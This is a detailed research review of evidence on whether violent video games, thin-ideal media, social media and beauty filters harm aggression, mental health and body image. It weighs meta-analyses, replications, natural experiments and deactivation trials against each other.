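In 2010 Anderson and colleagues pooled experiments, surveys and longitudinal studies and found effects of about r = 0.2 on aggressive thoughts, feelings and behaviour. For behaviour in experiments, the effect was r = 0.21 (d of about 0.43). They saw little sign of publication bias and reported that the better experiments found larger effects. Ferguson and Kilburn objected the same year in *Much Ado About Nothing*, noting that meta-analyses of the outcomes closest to serious aggression had found little effect.

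Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder then reanalysed Anderson's data. *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments* (Hilgard, 2016) explained that Anderson and colleagues had checked for bias only with trim-and-fill, a method of doubtful effectiveness. The reanalysis, published in 2017, added PET, PEESE and p-curve. P-curve examines how the p-values of significant results are spread. If there is a real effect and studies have decent power, most of the p-values will be far below 0.05. If there is no effect, they will be spread evenly. If researchers have tried different analyses until they got a significant result, the p-values may bunch just below 0.05.

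Among the "best-practice" experiments on aggressive behaviour, the p-curve was roughly flat and almost all the null results were missing. The better experiments may therefore have found larger effects simply because the filter on published results was stronger for them. Trim-and-fill had lowered the estimate from r = 0.21 to 0.18, while p-curve put it at 0.08. Across methods, Hilgard and his co-authors thought the true figure was 0.15 at most and might be as low as 0.02. An experiment needs about 140 people to have an 80% chance of detecting r = 0.21, and about 960 to detect r = 0.08. Four in five of the best-practice experiments had fewer than 140.

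Kepes, Bushman and Anderson replied with their own corrections, which included removing outliers and fitting a selection model with assumed publication odds. They accepted that selective publishing had damaged the field's knowledge, but most of their corrected estimates stayed fairly near the original, and they concluded that the overstatement was modest. Hilgard doubted that several of these adjustments could remove much bias. Both sides agreed that some bias existed, but their estimates of its size depended on the method they trusted, and they could not determine from the existing experiments which method was right. Hilgard had called for a preregistered collaborative study for that reason.

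The reanalysis did not cover the longitudinal studies, where the rival estimates are surprisingly close. Ferguson (2015) combined 101 studies of children and adolescents and found r = 0.06 for aggression, which he called minimal. Prescott and colleagues (2018) combined 24 longitudinal studies and found an effect of about 0.08 after adjusting for earlier aggression and other factors. They treated this as evidence that violent games lead to more physical aggression over time.

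Mathur and VanderWeele argued in *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis “Wars” on Violent Video Games* (2019) that meta-analyses conflicted partly because researchers usually reported one average effect and whether it was significant. They estimated how the true effects were distributed across studies and found mostly positive, very small effects in each of the rival meta-analyses. Critics objected in *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence that violent video game content* that this approach treats all the meta-analyses as equally sound. Mathur and VanderWeele answered that they had never claimed to resolve the methodological problems, and that a very small effect can still matter for a population when millions of people play.

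The critics had a point about method. For *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth* (2020), Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people. They had preregistered r = 0.10 as their smallest effect of interest, and the average came out at 0.059. No check suggested publication bias, and the PET-PEESE correction moved the figure only to 0.060. Yet study quality made a large difference:

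- Studies with a standardised measure of aggression averaged 0.026, against 0.113 for the others.
- Papers that cited no evidence against their own hypothesis averaged 0.114, against 0.032 for papers that did.
- The ten studies that scored highest on good practice averaged 0.012, with an interval that included zero.

So a symmetrical funnel plot does not guarantee an accurate average. If weak questionnaires inflate effects in large and small studies alike, the plot stays symmetrical and the corrections described above don't remove the inflation. The same could be true of body-image experiments, where a woman who guesses the hypothesis can rate herself lower whatever the size of the study. Drummond and colleagues are not neutral, since Ferguson, a co-author, has argued the sceptical side for years, and their comparison of the ten best studies was exploratory. But they also found slightly smaller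 effects over longer periods, which counts against the idea that small effects build up.

Newer individual studies have mostly found no effect. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues had 275 male students play a shooting game they had modified to be more or less violent, and the violence did not predict aggression (*Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*). *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* is a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the study's plan before the results existed. It covered 1,004 British teenagers and used their carers' ratings of aggression. Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues used play logs from games companies for 2,580 players instead of asking people how much they played (*Time spent playing two online shooters has no measurable effect*).

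*The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* reasonably defends the effect by arguing that if it is typically not large, some studies will miss it. How well this explains Hilgard's null result depends on the size of the true effect. If the true correlation were 0.08, an experiment with 275 people, like Hilgard's, would come out null about three times in four. If it were 0.21, the 2010 estimate, the experiment would have found it about 94% of the time. The null result therefore counts heavily against the 2010 estimate and hardly at all against the smaller one.

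Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026), in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, defend their two-year study of Czech adolescents against a reanalysis by Teng and Bushman. The two teams disagree partly over whether to score a child who names three games by the most violent one or by the sum or average of all three. Lacko and colleagues tried each method and found some differences, but no method consistently supported the theory that violent games cause aggression. Teng and Bushman also argue that the effects may have accumulated before the study began, and so appear as differences between children rather than changes in any one child. Defenders of the thin-ideal effect make nearly the same argument when they say that women in experiments have already seen thousands of thin-ideal pictures. This could be true in both fields, but it makes either theory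 hard to refute unless its supporters can say at what age or dose the effect should still be visible.

### Replications close to body image

A direct replication repeats an earlier study's procedure with new people. If the researchers preregister it and report it whatever happens, selection for significant results can't inflate the effect. Li and colleagues report that in SCORE, a large programme that tests claims from the social and behavioural sciences, half of the well-powered replications reproduced the original significant result, typically with a much smaller effect.

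In 2013 Calogero reported that women who saw themselves as objects to be looked at (self-objectification) were less likely to take part in activism for women, apparently because they were readier to see existing relations between the sexes as fair. After three surveys failed to find the link between self-objectification and that belief, *Two Preregistered Direct Replications of “Objects Don’t Object”* reported two further studies. Their Bayesian statistics, which can measure support for there being no effect, favoured no effect. This undermines the claim about the political consequences of self-objectification, but leaves open whether pictures cause self-objectification and whether self-objectification makes women unhappier with their bodies.

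The other replication is closer to the thin-ideal experiments but harder to interpret. Devine and colleagues (2022) had 419 young women judge 800 computer-generated pictures of female bodies as "overweight" or "not overweight". For some of the women, the share of thin bodies rose from 50% to 94% over the session. These women became more likely to call in-between bodies overweight, as if their idea of a normal body had shifted. Clearer Thinking, a group that replicates recent psychology studies, repeated the experiment in 2024 with 201 women. The key coefficient fell from 3.85 to 0.53 and was no longer statistically significant.

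The replicators warn against reading much into this. The shift should appear mainly in bodies that people find hard to classify, which were those with a body mass index of roughly 23 to 32. Devine's team had grouped those pictures with the "overweight" ones, so they rarely appeared once thin bodies became more common. In the last 200 trials, a woman in that condition had about a one-in-three chance of seeing the picture with an index of 23 even once. The original sample had been large for a different reason, and the calculation suggesting that 200 women would be enough relied on a wrong guess about which pictures would matter. Devine and colleagues agreed with this account.

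The warning is fair, and the detailed data partly support it. In the original study, women who had seen mostly thin bodies called the index-23 picture overweight 25% of the time, against 10% for the others. The replication found a difference in the same direction, 16% against 11%, but the 16% comes from only 51 viewings. But the two studies' intervals for the key coefficient, 3.10 to 4.61 and −0.38 to 1.43, do not overlap, so the original estimate was probably too large even if the effect is real. FORRT's *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women's Judgments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "failed". That is accurate, but a reader who only counts outcomes won't learn from it how weak the test was.

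The original paper also contains a null result that matters more here. Devine and colleagues predicted that seeing many thin bodies would change how women judged their own bodies, but did not find this effect. The replicators did not test this prediction again.

Neither replication repeats the basic thin-ideal experiment, and it is unclear whether anyone has run a preregistered, multi-site version of it. Such a study would need modest resources by the standards of such projects. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.15, researchers would need about 700 women per group, which 14 laboratories could reach by recruiting 50 per group each.

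## Whether short-term effects last

Even a large replication across many laboratories would measure only how women feel a few minutes after seeing the pictures, and few experimenters have asked again later. *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes on perception* reports two randomised studies in which women who looked at larger bodies became more satisfied with their own size and were still more satisfied 24 hours later. Some of that persistence could come from women remembering and repeating their earlier answers. Even if all of it is real, a day is much shorter than the months or years that people usually have in mind when they talk about harm.

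### Repeating the exposure

The same research group then tested a week of exposure in *Does repeatedly viewing overweight versus underweight images change perception of and satisfaction* (Bould, Noonan and colleagues, 2020). The 93 participants, women aged 18 to 30, each took home a laptop. Twice a day, they spent five minutes looking at photographs of eight people and pressing a key to show whether each picture was of the same person as the one before. The researchers had altered the photographs to make the people look underweight, overweight or neither, depending on the participant's group. The average participant saw about 1,900 pictures.

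The week of training changed how participants saw other women. When they sorted 90 pictures of bodies afterwards, those who had trained on underweight bodies labelled about six more as overweight than the middle group did. Their satisfaction with their own size hardly changed. On a ten-point scale, the underweight group finished 0.16 points more satisfied than the middle group (95% interval −0.56 to 0.88). Scores at the start had a standard deviation of about 2, so the interval is roughly −0.28 to 0.44 standard deviations. It just excludes the average drop of 0.3 standard deviations that reviewers report for single sessions, but easily includes a drop of 0.15.

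The pictures were mild, however, because the researchers deliberately chose versions that only about half of an earlier panel had called underweight. As Bould told Dolan (2020), in *Repeatedly viewing underweight women doesn’t alter women’s body satisfaction*, they used altered photographs of real women instead of airbrushed magazine images, so the effect of idealised photos on Instagram remains unknown. The women's ideals may also have shifted. Those who had seen underweight bodies built a thinner ideal figure on a computer avatar (p = 0.03), though the evidence weakened once the researchers adjusted for things like time spent on other media (p = 0.10). If people adopt a thinner standard first and become unhappy with themselves later, a week is too short to detect that unhappiness.

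In the longest experiment, Stice, Spangler and Agras (2001) randomly assigned 219 adolescent girls to receive either a 15-month subscription to a fashion magazine or no subscription. On average, the subscription made no detectable difference to the girls' body dissatisfaction, dieting, bulimic symptoms or acceptance of the thin ideal. But girls who already felt under pressure to be thin did worse with the magazine than similar girls without it.

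The trial's main weakness is that the two groups' exposure differed little. Girls without a subscription could still buy or borrow the magazine, and both groups saw television and advertising, so the trial tested the effect of adding one magazine to ordinary media use. The trial was also small, with about 110 girls per group. At that size, a plain comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.38 standard deviations and would probably have missed a lasting effect half as large. The finding about girls under pressure comes from an even smaller subset and needs confirming before anyone relies on it.

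### Following people who choose their own media

In panel surveys, researchers ask the same people the same questions two or more times. These surveys can cover years, and they measure the media people really use. Harrison and Hefner (2006), in *Media Exposure, Current and Future Body Ideals, and Disordered Eating*, surveyed 257 preadolescent girls twice, a year apart. Girls who watched more television at the start reported more disordered eating a year later and wanted to have thinner bodies when they grew up. This held after the researchers adjusted for the girls' age, race, perceived size, and eating and ideals in the first survey. None of the media measures predicted a thinner ideal for the girls' current bodies.

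*Is dieting advice from magazines helpful or harmful?* (2007) reports on 2,516 American middle and high school students in *Project EAT* who answered questions in 1999 and again in 2004. Girls who most often read magazine articles about dieting had twice the odds of unhealthy weight control five years later, such as fasting or skipping meals, compared with girls who read none. Their odds of extreme methods, such as vomiting or using laxatives, were three times as high. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 5% of non-readers used extreme methods, three times the odds would mean that about 14% of frequent readers did, not 15%. The researchers found no significant association in boys. Because these articles give advice in words, this is one of the few long-term findings that are relevant to text as well as pictures.

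Both results could occur even if the media had no effect. In reverse causation, the supposed effect produces the supposed cause, as when a girl who has decided to lose weight starts reading about diets. In confounding, a third factor causes both. For example, a mother who is always on a diet may leave diet magazines lying around and also pass on the habit of dieting.

Adjusting for how the girls ate at the start removes only part of this problem, because a questionnaire is a rough measure. Two girls with the same score in 1999 may go on to eat differently, and the one who reads dieting articles may be the one about to start a diet. The reading and the behaviour share an obvious motive, so the adjustment may have missed a lot. That could be enough to explain even a threefold difference, which would normally be hard to explain this way.

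Links between general social media use and later body image are much weaker, at −0.08 in de Valle's review. In *There Is No Evidence That Time Spent on Social Media…*, Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues pooled 46 studies and found no good evidence of a link between how long young people use these platforms and their mental health. Part of the contrast may arise because studies of general use measure exposure crudely.

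### When a technology arrives from outside

In a natural experiment, something other than people's own choice determines who gets exposed and when. Television reached the Nadroga province of Fiji in 1995. Doctors had then recorded only one case of anorexia in the country, and families encouraged hearty appetites. Within a month, researchers surveyed 63 girls at two secondary schools, and three years later they surveyed 65 other girls in the same year groups. The share with a high score on a standard questionnaire about eating attitudes rose from 12.7% to 29.2%. No girl in 1995 reported making herself vomit to control her weight, but 11.3% did in 1998. Bingeing did not increase.

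These changes are large, but the samples were small, so the 95% interval for the rise in high scores runs from about 3 to 30 percentage points. Attributing the changes to television also requires assuming that nothing else affecting how girls eat changed over those three years, and the survey included no comparison province without television. The researchers noted that Fiji was moving from subsistence farming to a cash economy, with more consumerism and more pressure on young people to find paid work. In interviews, 77% of the girls said that television had influenced their body image, but they might have believed this even if wage work and new customs had caused most of the change.

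A later survey of 523 Fijian girls, however, found no link between a girl's own viewing and her eating disorder symptoms after the researchers adjusted for factors such as urban location and body shape, according to fijivillage's *Study finds link between eating disorders and watching TV*. The strongest predictor was how many of her friends and schoolmates had access to television. Perhaps television changes what a whole group admires. If so, an experiment that shows pictures to one person at a time will miss most of the effect. Or perhaps girls whose friends had televisions differed in other ways that the survey didn't measure.

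Facebook's early growth offers the comparison group that Fiji lacked. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then reached other American colleges in stages over two and a half years. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the opening dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health. Their method, difference-in-differences, works like this:

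effect = (change at colleges that got Facebook) − (change over the same period at colleges still waiting)

Subtracting removes any fixed difference between colleges and the effects of anything that affected all students alike, such as a recession. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two sets of colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

On that assumption, Facebook worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to raising the number of students with depression from 25 to 27 in every hundred. The effects were larger for students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus or outside fraternities and sororities. The estimates for anorexia and bulimia were close to zero, but they are weak evidence about idealised pictures, because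 Facebook at the time had no news feed and no general photo sharing.

Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts that mental health at different colleges would have followed parallel trends without Facebook. Facebook opened first at elite universities and last at a range of colleges that included community colleges. Students in the first group already had worse mental health, by about as much as the effect that Braghieri and colleagues report. Suppose distress rises by a tenth everywhere for reasons unrelated to Facebook. A college that has Facebook and starts at 30% goes to 33%, and one that doesn't have it yet and starts at 20% goes to 22%. The difference-in-differences estimate would then be one percentage point, none of it caused by Facebook.

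The estimate is also statistically significant only when both extremes are included. Without the first group of colleges, it falls to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040. Braghieri and colleagues replied that dropping this group could bias the estimate downwards, because its students had used Facebook the longest and some of the team's analysis suggests larger effects on students at higher risk. Eckles answered that the mental health of students at higher baseline risk might have followed a different path anyway.

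Braghieri and colleagues have two stronger defences. Before Facebook arrived, mental health at the different groups of colleges showed no sign of diverging, although Eckles notes that the margins of error were wide enough to hide some divergence. They also compared students in the same college and the same survey who had had access for different lengths of time, such as final-year students and first-years. This comparison doesn't need parallel trends between colleges, but it does assume that the gap between older and newer students would otherwise have been steady. It also showed worse mental health with longer access. I think an effect between zero and 0.1 fits all of this evidence.

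### Paying people to stop

A deactivation experiment pays randomly chosen users to stop using a service and compares them with users who keep using it. Random assignment deals with confounding, and people stay off for weeks instead of minutes. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their subjective well-being rose, and they used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

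The largest trial, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), followed in 2020. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Since everyone deactivated for a while, anyone could believe they were in the treatment group, which makes expectations less likely to produce a difference. At the end, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

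Staying off Facebook improved this index by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.09, which excludes average effects of both zero and 0.1. Staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this result was no longer significant after adjusting for the many outcomes tested. Averaged over both platforms, the change is equivalent to 4 people in every 100 saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The average psychological intervention improves well-being by 0.27 standard deviations. An unplanned analysis found a larger improvement, 0.111, among women aged 18 to 24 who stayed off Instagram.

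These figures measure the effect of one person leaving while their friends stay, for five weeks longer than the control group, before an unusually stressful election. Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part. Those who gave up Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the trial compares Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube and web browsing. None of the three questions was about body image, which may be affected more. A smaller trial by Thai and colleagues (2023) found that young people with emotional distress felt better about their appearance and weight after cutting down on social media.

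Allcott and colleagues also used the large trial to check survey methods directly. They analysed their data as if they had never run an experiment, first by comparing people who used the platforms more with people who used them less, and then by following the same people over time. Compared with the experimental results, these estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. That is a good reason to give panel surveys, including those on magazines and television, less weight than trials.

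### The dispute over Ferguson's meta-analysis

In 2024, Ferguson, the sceptic in the video game debate, pooled 27 experiments on social media and found an average effect no different from zero. He concluded that the result undermined claims by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge that cutting social media time would improve adolescents' mental health.

Critics replied that the average mixed things that don't belong together. As After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* pointed out, seven of the studies exposed people to social media instead of reducing their use. Ferguson had also combined each study's outcomes, from depression to passing moods, into one number. In Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, David Stein took the effect sizes that Ferguson had assigned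 to the 21 studies outside the laboratory and sorted them by how long people had cut down. Positive numbers mean that people felt better with less social media:

| Length of reduction | Studies | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 3 | −0.18 |
| One week | 8 | +0.02 |
| More than one week | 10 | +0.20 |

Stein also disputes several of the numbers. The result most favourable to social media, −0.365, came from a study that Stein says found the opposite. One of that study's researchers thanked Stein for describing it accurately. Ferguson replied that he was "comfortable with" his own interpretation of the data.

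*Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, a journal article by Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), repeated the analysis without seven studies that did not reduce use. Breaks shorter than a week made people feel worse (−0.175) and longer ones made them feel better (+0.156), with the benefit peaking at around three weeks. Haidt and Twenge had predicted an early dip as a withdrawal effect, but missing something enjoyable for a day would produce the same dip, so it doesn't show dependence.

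Matthew Jané, who maintains a public database of these trials, thought both sides had handled the statistics badly. In *A Response to Jonathan Haidt's Response*, Jané objected that the critics' tables do not "clearly indicate" that breaks of several weeks help. Jané's own analysis, *The Effect of Social Media Reduction on Depression and Anxiety*, found no sign of withdrawal in the first week and found that the benefit had faded slightly by the fourth. Its effect sizes aren't reliable, because the published code divides by average scores instead of standard deviations.

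In Stein's figures, longer studies were also more likely to measure depression or anxiety, a pattern both sides have said little about. Among studies that did, one-week breaks averaged +0.25 and longer breaks +0.27. Much of the apparent growth over time therefore comes from what the researchers measured. This removes most of the evidence that the benefit builds up from week to week. It doesn't support Ferguson's estimate of zero, though, because +0.25 is a real benefit if the studies are sound.

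The size of the benefit is disputed. Males argues in *Researchers agree on a solid consensus in the great “meta-analysis” quarrel* that every reanalysis confirms that social media has almost no effect. That overstates the agreement, because an effect of 0.2 would matter if it were real, but the studies behind that estimate were mostly small. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials of at least a week's abstinence, with estimates from 0.02 to 0.47 and a weighted average of 0.11. The trial with 20 times as many people found about half that average, which is the pattern selective publication produces. The World Happiness Report (2026) nevertheless counts reduction experiments and natural experiments among seven lines of evidence that social media is not reasonably safe for adolescents. Its strongest claims concern direct harms such as sextortion and cyberbullying, which don't depend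 on these averages.

### Do small effects add up?

Defenders of media effects often argue that a small daily effect could become a large one over years. A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose each day's exposure lowers a woman's body rating by s standard deviations, and a share k of any drop is still there the next day. After n days the total drop is

s × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

If s is the 0.3 from laboratory experiments and half of each drop is left after a day, the total levels off at about 0.6 within a week. If 90% is left, the total reaches 1.6 within a week and eventually 3.0, which is larger than the height difference between Dutch men and women. No study finds a drop anywhere near that large, and Bould and colleagues' interval rules out even 0.6. So either the laboratory figure is too large, or the effect fades almost completely overnight or shrinks as people get used to the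 pictures.

A more plausible version has a tiny daily effect. With s = 0.02 and 90% left each day, the total drop levels off at 0.2, although an experimenter would need about 39,000 people per group to detect a single day's effect. But only about 3% of that drop would remain after five weeks without exposure, so people who left Facebook or Instagram for that long should have gained about 0.2. They gained 0.04 to 0.06, which fits slower fading better. If 99% is left each day, five weeks off would undo only 30% of the drop, and a gain of 0.05 would imply a total drop of about 0.17. This calculation relies on results about mood and assumes that the apps people switched to did no harm.

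Accumulation has two rivals. Habituation means that people react less as exposure continues, and self-selection means that unhappier people choose more of the content in the first place. Each predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Before exposure | As exposure continues | After it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | No gap | Gap grows, then levels off | Gap closes gradually |
| Habituation | No gap | Gap shrinks | Little change |
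| Self-selection | Gap already there | Gap stays | Gap stays |

The best evidence that effects accumulate comes from the Facebook rollout, where students with five semesters of access were about a third more likely to have a depression diagnosis than students with none. Most of the other evidence gives less support to accumulation. A week of repeated pictures did not lower satisfaction, a 15-month magazine subscription had no average effect, and the benefit of quitting social media doesn't clearly grow after the first week. Effects in the video game studies were also slightly smaller over longer periods. Self-selection can't explain the gains in randomised trials, but it probably explains part of the link between dieting articles and later vomiting. Eckles's worry about elite colleges is also a worry about selection.

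None of this rules out a small effect on body image that builds slowly over several years. A repeat of the magazine trial would need roughly 4,400 girls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting effect of 0.06 standard deviations, about the size of the effect of leaving Facebook. The original trial, by Stice and colleagues, had about 110 in each group.

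## Beauty filters and comparison with an altered self

Women in thin-ideal experiments look at images of other people, whereas a beauty filter shows users their own face, made slimmer and with smoother skin. Users may therefore compare themselves unfavorably with their own altered image rather than with a model's.

### What a filter does to a face

In *The effects of real-time Augmented Reality Filters on self-esteem*, Theuvenet (2026) describes building two filters for a student experiment. The software finds the face in the camera feed and marks the lips, eyes, nose and outline as reference points. It then fits a three-dimensional mesh to those points and alters the mesh, so the changes follow the person's movements and expressions. The beautifying filter enlarged and coloured the lips, shrank the nose, narrowed the face, whitened the eyes and smoothed the skin.

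Commercial filters make similar changes. Lauren Miller of Swinburne University of Technology examined 225 beautifying Instagram filters and found that they repeated the same narrow set of beauty standards, according to Plastic Surgery Practice, a trade publication. Most of those filters may no longer be available, since Meta decided to remove the vast majority of filters from its platforms by late 2025, according to the university's *New research finds Instagram promotes white appearances, cultural appropriation and plastic surgery* (2025). Miller expects people to keep editing their faces in other apps, where the changes are harder to spot.

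The experiments below seem to have used filters that apply changes a designer chose in advance, while newer tools can redraw the whole face with a generative model. Both show people an improved version of themselves, but results from a subtle slimming filter may not carry over to a generated portrait.

### Wider gap or narrower gap

Self-discrepancy theory, which the psychologist Tory Higgins set out in 1987, holds that people feel worse the further they think they are from how they would like to be. A magazine model can raise that ideal, but a viewer can dismiss her as someone with different bones and a professional photographer. A filtered version of one's own face is harder to dismiss and may seem within reach.

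The theory doesn't predict whether a filter will widen or narrow the gap between how a woman thinks she looks and how she wants to look. The gap widens if she adopts the filtered face as her new ideal, but narrows if she takes it as a sign that she already looks rather good.

*Augmented self* (Javornik, Marder and colleagues, 2021) found that virtual make-up can widen or narrow the gap between how attractive people think they are and how attractive they would like to be. Participants looked into either an ordinary mirror or a digital one that added make-up, and rated both. In the first experiment, the digital mirror widened the gap for people who already liked their looks, mainly because they rated their actual attractiveness lower. In the second, it narrowed the gap for people who disliked their looks, because they lowered their ideal. This is close to the opposite of the pattern for thin-ideal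 pictures, which usually affect people most when they are already unhappy with their bodies. However, each finding comes from a single experiment, and all the ratings were momentary.

### The slimming-filter experiment

Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz tested whether a filtered self is a harsher standard than a filtered stranger. Their online experiment had 187 American participants aged 19 to 66, of whom 156 were women and 153 were white. Participants first answered questions about their body image and social media use. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups:

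- 63 people put a face-slimming filter from the Snow app on their own image
- 79 people watched a video of someone else using the same filter
- 45 people put a filter on their own image that only tinted it blue

Afterwards, all participants answered questions about body-dysmorphic thoughts, or preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that others barely notice. Reynolds (2025), in *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others*, quotes one item, "If I could look just the way I wish, I would be much happier". Other questions covered the gap between current and ideal body size, desire to lose weight, self-objectification, attitudes to fat people and preference for the filtered image over the real face.

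Dolan (2025) reports in *Social self-comparison* that the people who slimmed their own faces did worse than both other groups on all of these. Those who watched the video showed some of the same effects, more weakly. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz call the process social self-comparison.

Neither article gives standardised effect sizes. Reynolds reports that filter users had 11% stronger anti-fat attitudes, but that figure can't be converted to d without the spread of scores. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026), a systematic review, reports which effects were significant but not how large they were. With 63 people in one group and 45 in the other, the experiment is about as precise as the earlier example with 50 per group, where significant estimates averaged about 0.5 whether the true effect was zero or 0.3. So even a large reported effect would be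 weak evidence that one's own filtered face does more harm than a picture of a model.

The experiment has other weaknesses:

- The question about comparison wasn't the same for everyone. People who saw their own image answered about comparing themselves with that image, and people who watched the video answered about comparing themselves with the other person. A higher score on one question than on another doesn't necessarily mean more comparison.
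- The groups are oddly uneven. If everyone had an equal chance of joining each group, sizes this unequal would occur about one time in a hundred. Soman and colleagues note that the researchers excluded participants who used unauthorised filters, which could hardly happen to someone watching a video. If people dropped out of the groups for different reasons, the remaining groups may have differed before they saw any filter.
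- Preferring a slimmed face to one's real face more often than people prefer a blue one is not very surprising, and it may say little about harm.

Participants could also guess the hypothesis, as in the thin-ideal experiments. Taken at face value, the results suggest that ratings shifted within one session. The experiment had no follow-up, so we can't tell whether the shift lasted.

### Why mediation does not prove the pathway

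Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz also analysed how the filter might produce its effects. In a mediation analysis, researchers ask whether an exposure changes an outcome by way of something in between. Here the exposure was the filter, the proposed step in between was body-dysmorphic thoughts, and one of the outcomes was the desire to lose weight. The calculation is

indirect effect = a × b

where a is the filter's effect on dysmorphic thoughts, and b is how much more people want to lose weight for each extra point on dysmorphic thoughts, among people who used the same filter.

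The researchers found significant indirect effects through dysmorphic thoughts on all the outcomes, mainly when they compared the slimming filter with the blue one. Answers to the comparison questions mediated the effects on self-objectification, desire to lose weight and anti-fat attitudes, but not on body-size discrepancy or preference for the filtered image.

Random assignment lets researchers interpret a as the filter's causal effect on dysmorphic thoughts, but it does not let them interpret b as the effect of those thoughts on the desire to lose weight, because nobody was assigned to have the thoughts. Suppose the filter raises dysmorphic thoughts by 0.4 standard deviations and separately raises the desire to lose weight by 0.2, and the thoughts have no influence on that desire. Suppose also that women who have disliked their looks for years score high on both, and that this makes b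 equal to 0.5. The indirect effect is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the analysis would attribute the filter's whole effect on the desire to lose weight to dysmorphic thoughts, although they caused none of it.

The data would also look much the same if the filter made people want to lose weight and that desire then made them dwell on their flaws. Asking about the thoughts first and the desire a day later would help establish the order, but some women's long-standing dislike of their looks could still explain both. To test the pathway properly, researchers would have to change the thoughts, for example by giving some filter users a task that interrupts their dwelling on flaws, and see whether the desire to lose weight also falls.

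An indirect effect can be significant even when the groups' average outcomes barely differ. "The filter increased people's desire to lose weight" and "dysmorphic thoughts mediated the filter's effect on that desire" are therefore separate findings, but Dolan's article treats them as one.

### Eight studies

Soman and colleagues searched two databases for research on AI-altered images of people's own appearance, found 624 records and judged eight studies eligible. They class Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's study as the only randomised experiment, and the mirror research by Javornik and colleagues as a report of three experiments and a survey. The other six are two cross-sectional studies, one interview study and three mixed-methods studies. Two of the mixed-methods studies included experiments, but neither involved a beauty filter. One tested virtual bodies that researchers had built from scans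 of the participants. In the other, 32 students and recent graduates worked together by video, either showing their own faces or using cartoon avatars. Their self-esteem was about one standard deviation higher with the avatars, perhaps because nobody could see them.

The review's main conclusion is that the harm is concentrated in idealising images. Three findings bear on this, and none is as firm as the conclusion:

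- Among 536 British users of Instagram face filters, those who used them to show an ideal self reported less self-acceptance (β = −0.269). Those who used them to look transformed, or to show their true selves, reported slightly more. The survey measured people's motives for using filters, and the same filter could serve all three motives.
- Among 340 students at San Diego State University, use of appearance-improving TikTok filters and use of "goofy" ones were each associated with concern about body image when the researchers tested them separately. Only the link with appearance-improving filters remained when they tested both together. Playful filters therefore seem to have no link of their own, but people who use them often use the other kind as well.
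- Theuvenet summarises a 2024 study by Dijkslag and colleagues, *To beautify or uglify!*, in which body satisfaction fell after beautifying filters and did not change significantly after distorting ones. This is closer to a direct test, although one significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the two filters had different effects.

The review doesn't include Dijkslag's study, probably because the search required a term such as "self-discrepancy", "ideal self" or "self-comparison" in a paper's title, abstract or keywords. Such a search favours researchers who already explain filters in those terms, which makes the review's conclusion that self-discrepancy is the central mechanism less convincing.

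It is still plausible that beauty filters prompt more unfavourable self-comparison than playful filters. People have little reason to compare themselves unfavourably with a face that has had dog ears added. But the evidence for this difference is mostly about who chooses which filter.

Student experiments have not found the expected differences. Theuvenet randomly assigned 11 women to a beautifying filter or one that widened the face and darkened the skin under the eyes. Each woman recorded a video of herself, believing that another participant would watch it. Overall self-esteem fell slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them. With groups of six and five, only an effect of nearly two standard deviations would have been easy to detect. Because every woman used a filter, the study can't show whether the filters or simply watching oneself on video lowered the scores.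 In another student project, *#nofilter How beauty filters affect the internalization of beauty ideals*, 103 women saw AI-generated pictures of other women with or without a beauty filter, again without the expected difference. Both studies were far too small to show that filters have no effect.

### What the surveys add

A survey taken at one time can't show whether using beauty filters makes people feel worse about their looks or whether people who already feel worse use filters more. Surveys do often measure how people usually feel, so they seem to address lasting harm, which the experiments don't.

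A link between editing selfies and satisfaction with appearance can depend on which variables researchers adjust for. In *The effects of social media and photo-editing applications on body image*, Bugeja, Spirou and Raman (2026) asked 169 Australian women aged 18 to 35 how often they used editing apps on selfies before posting them. Women who edited more often were less satisfied with their appearance (p = 0.044), but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for self-esteem (p = 0.525).

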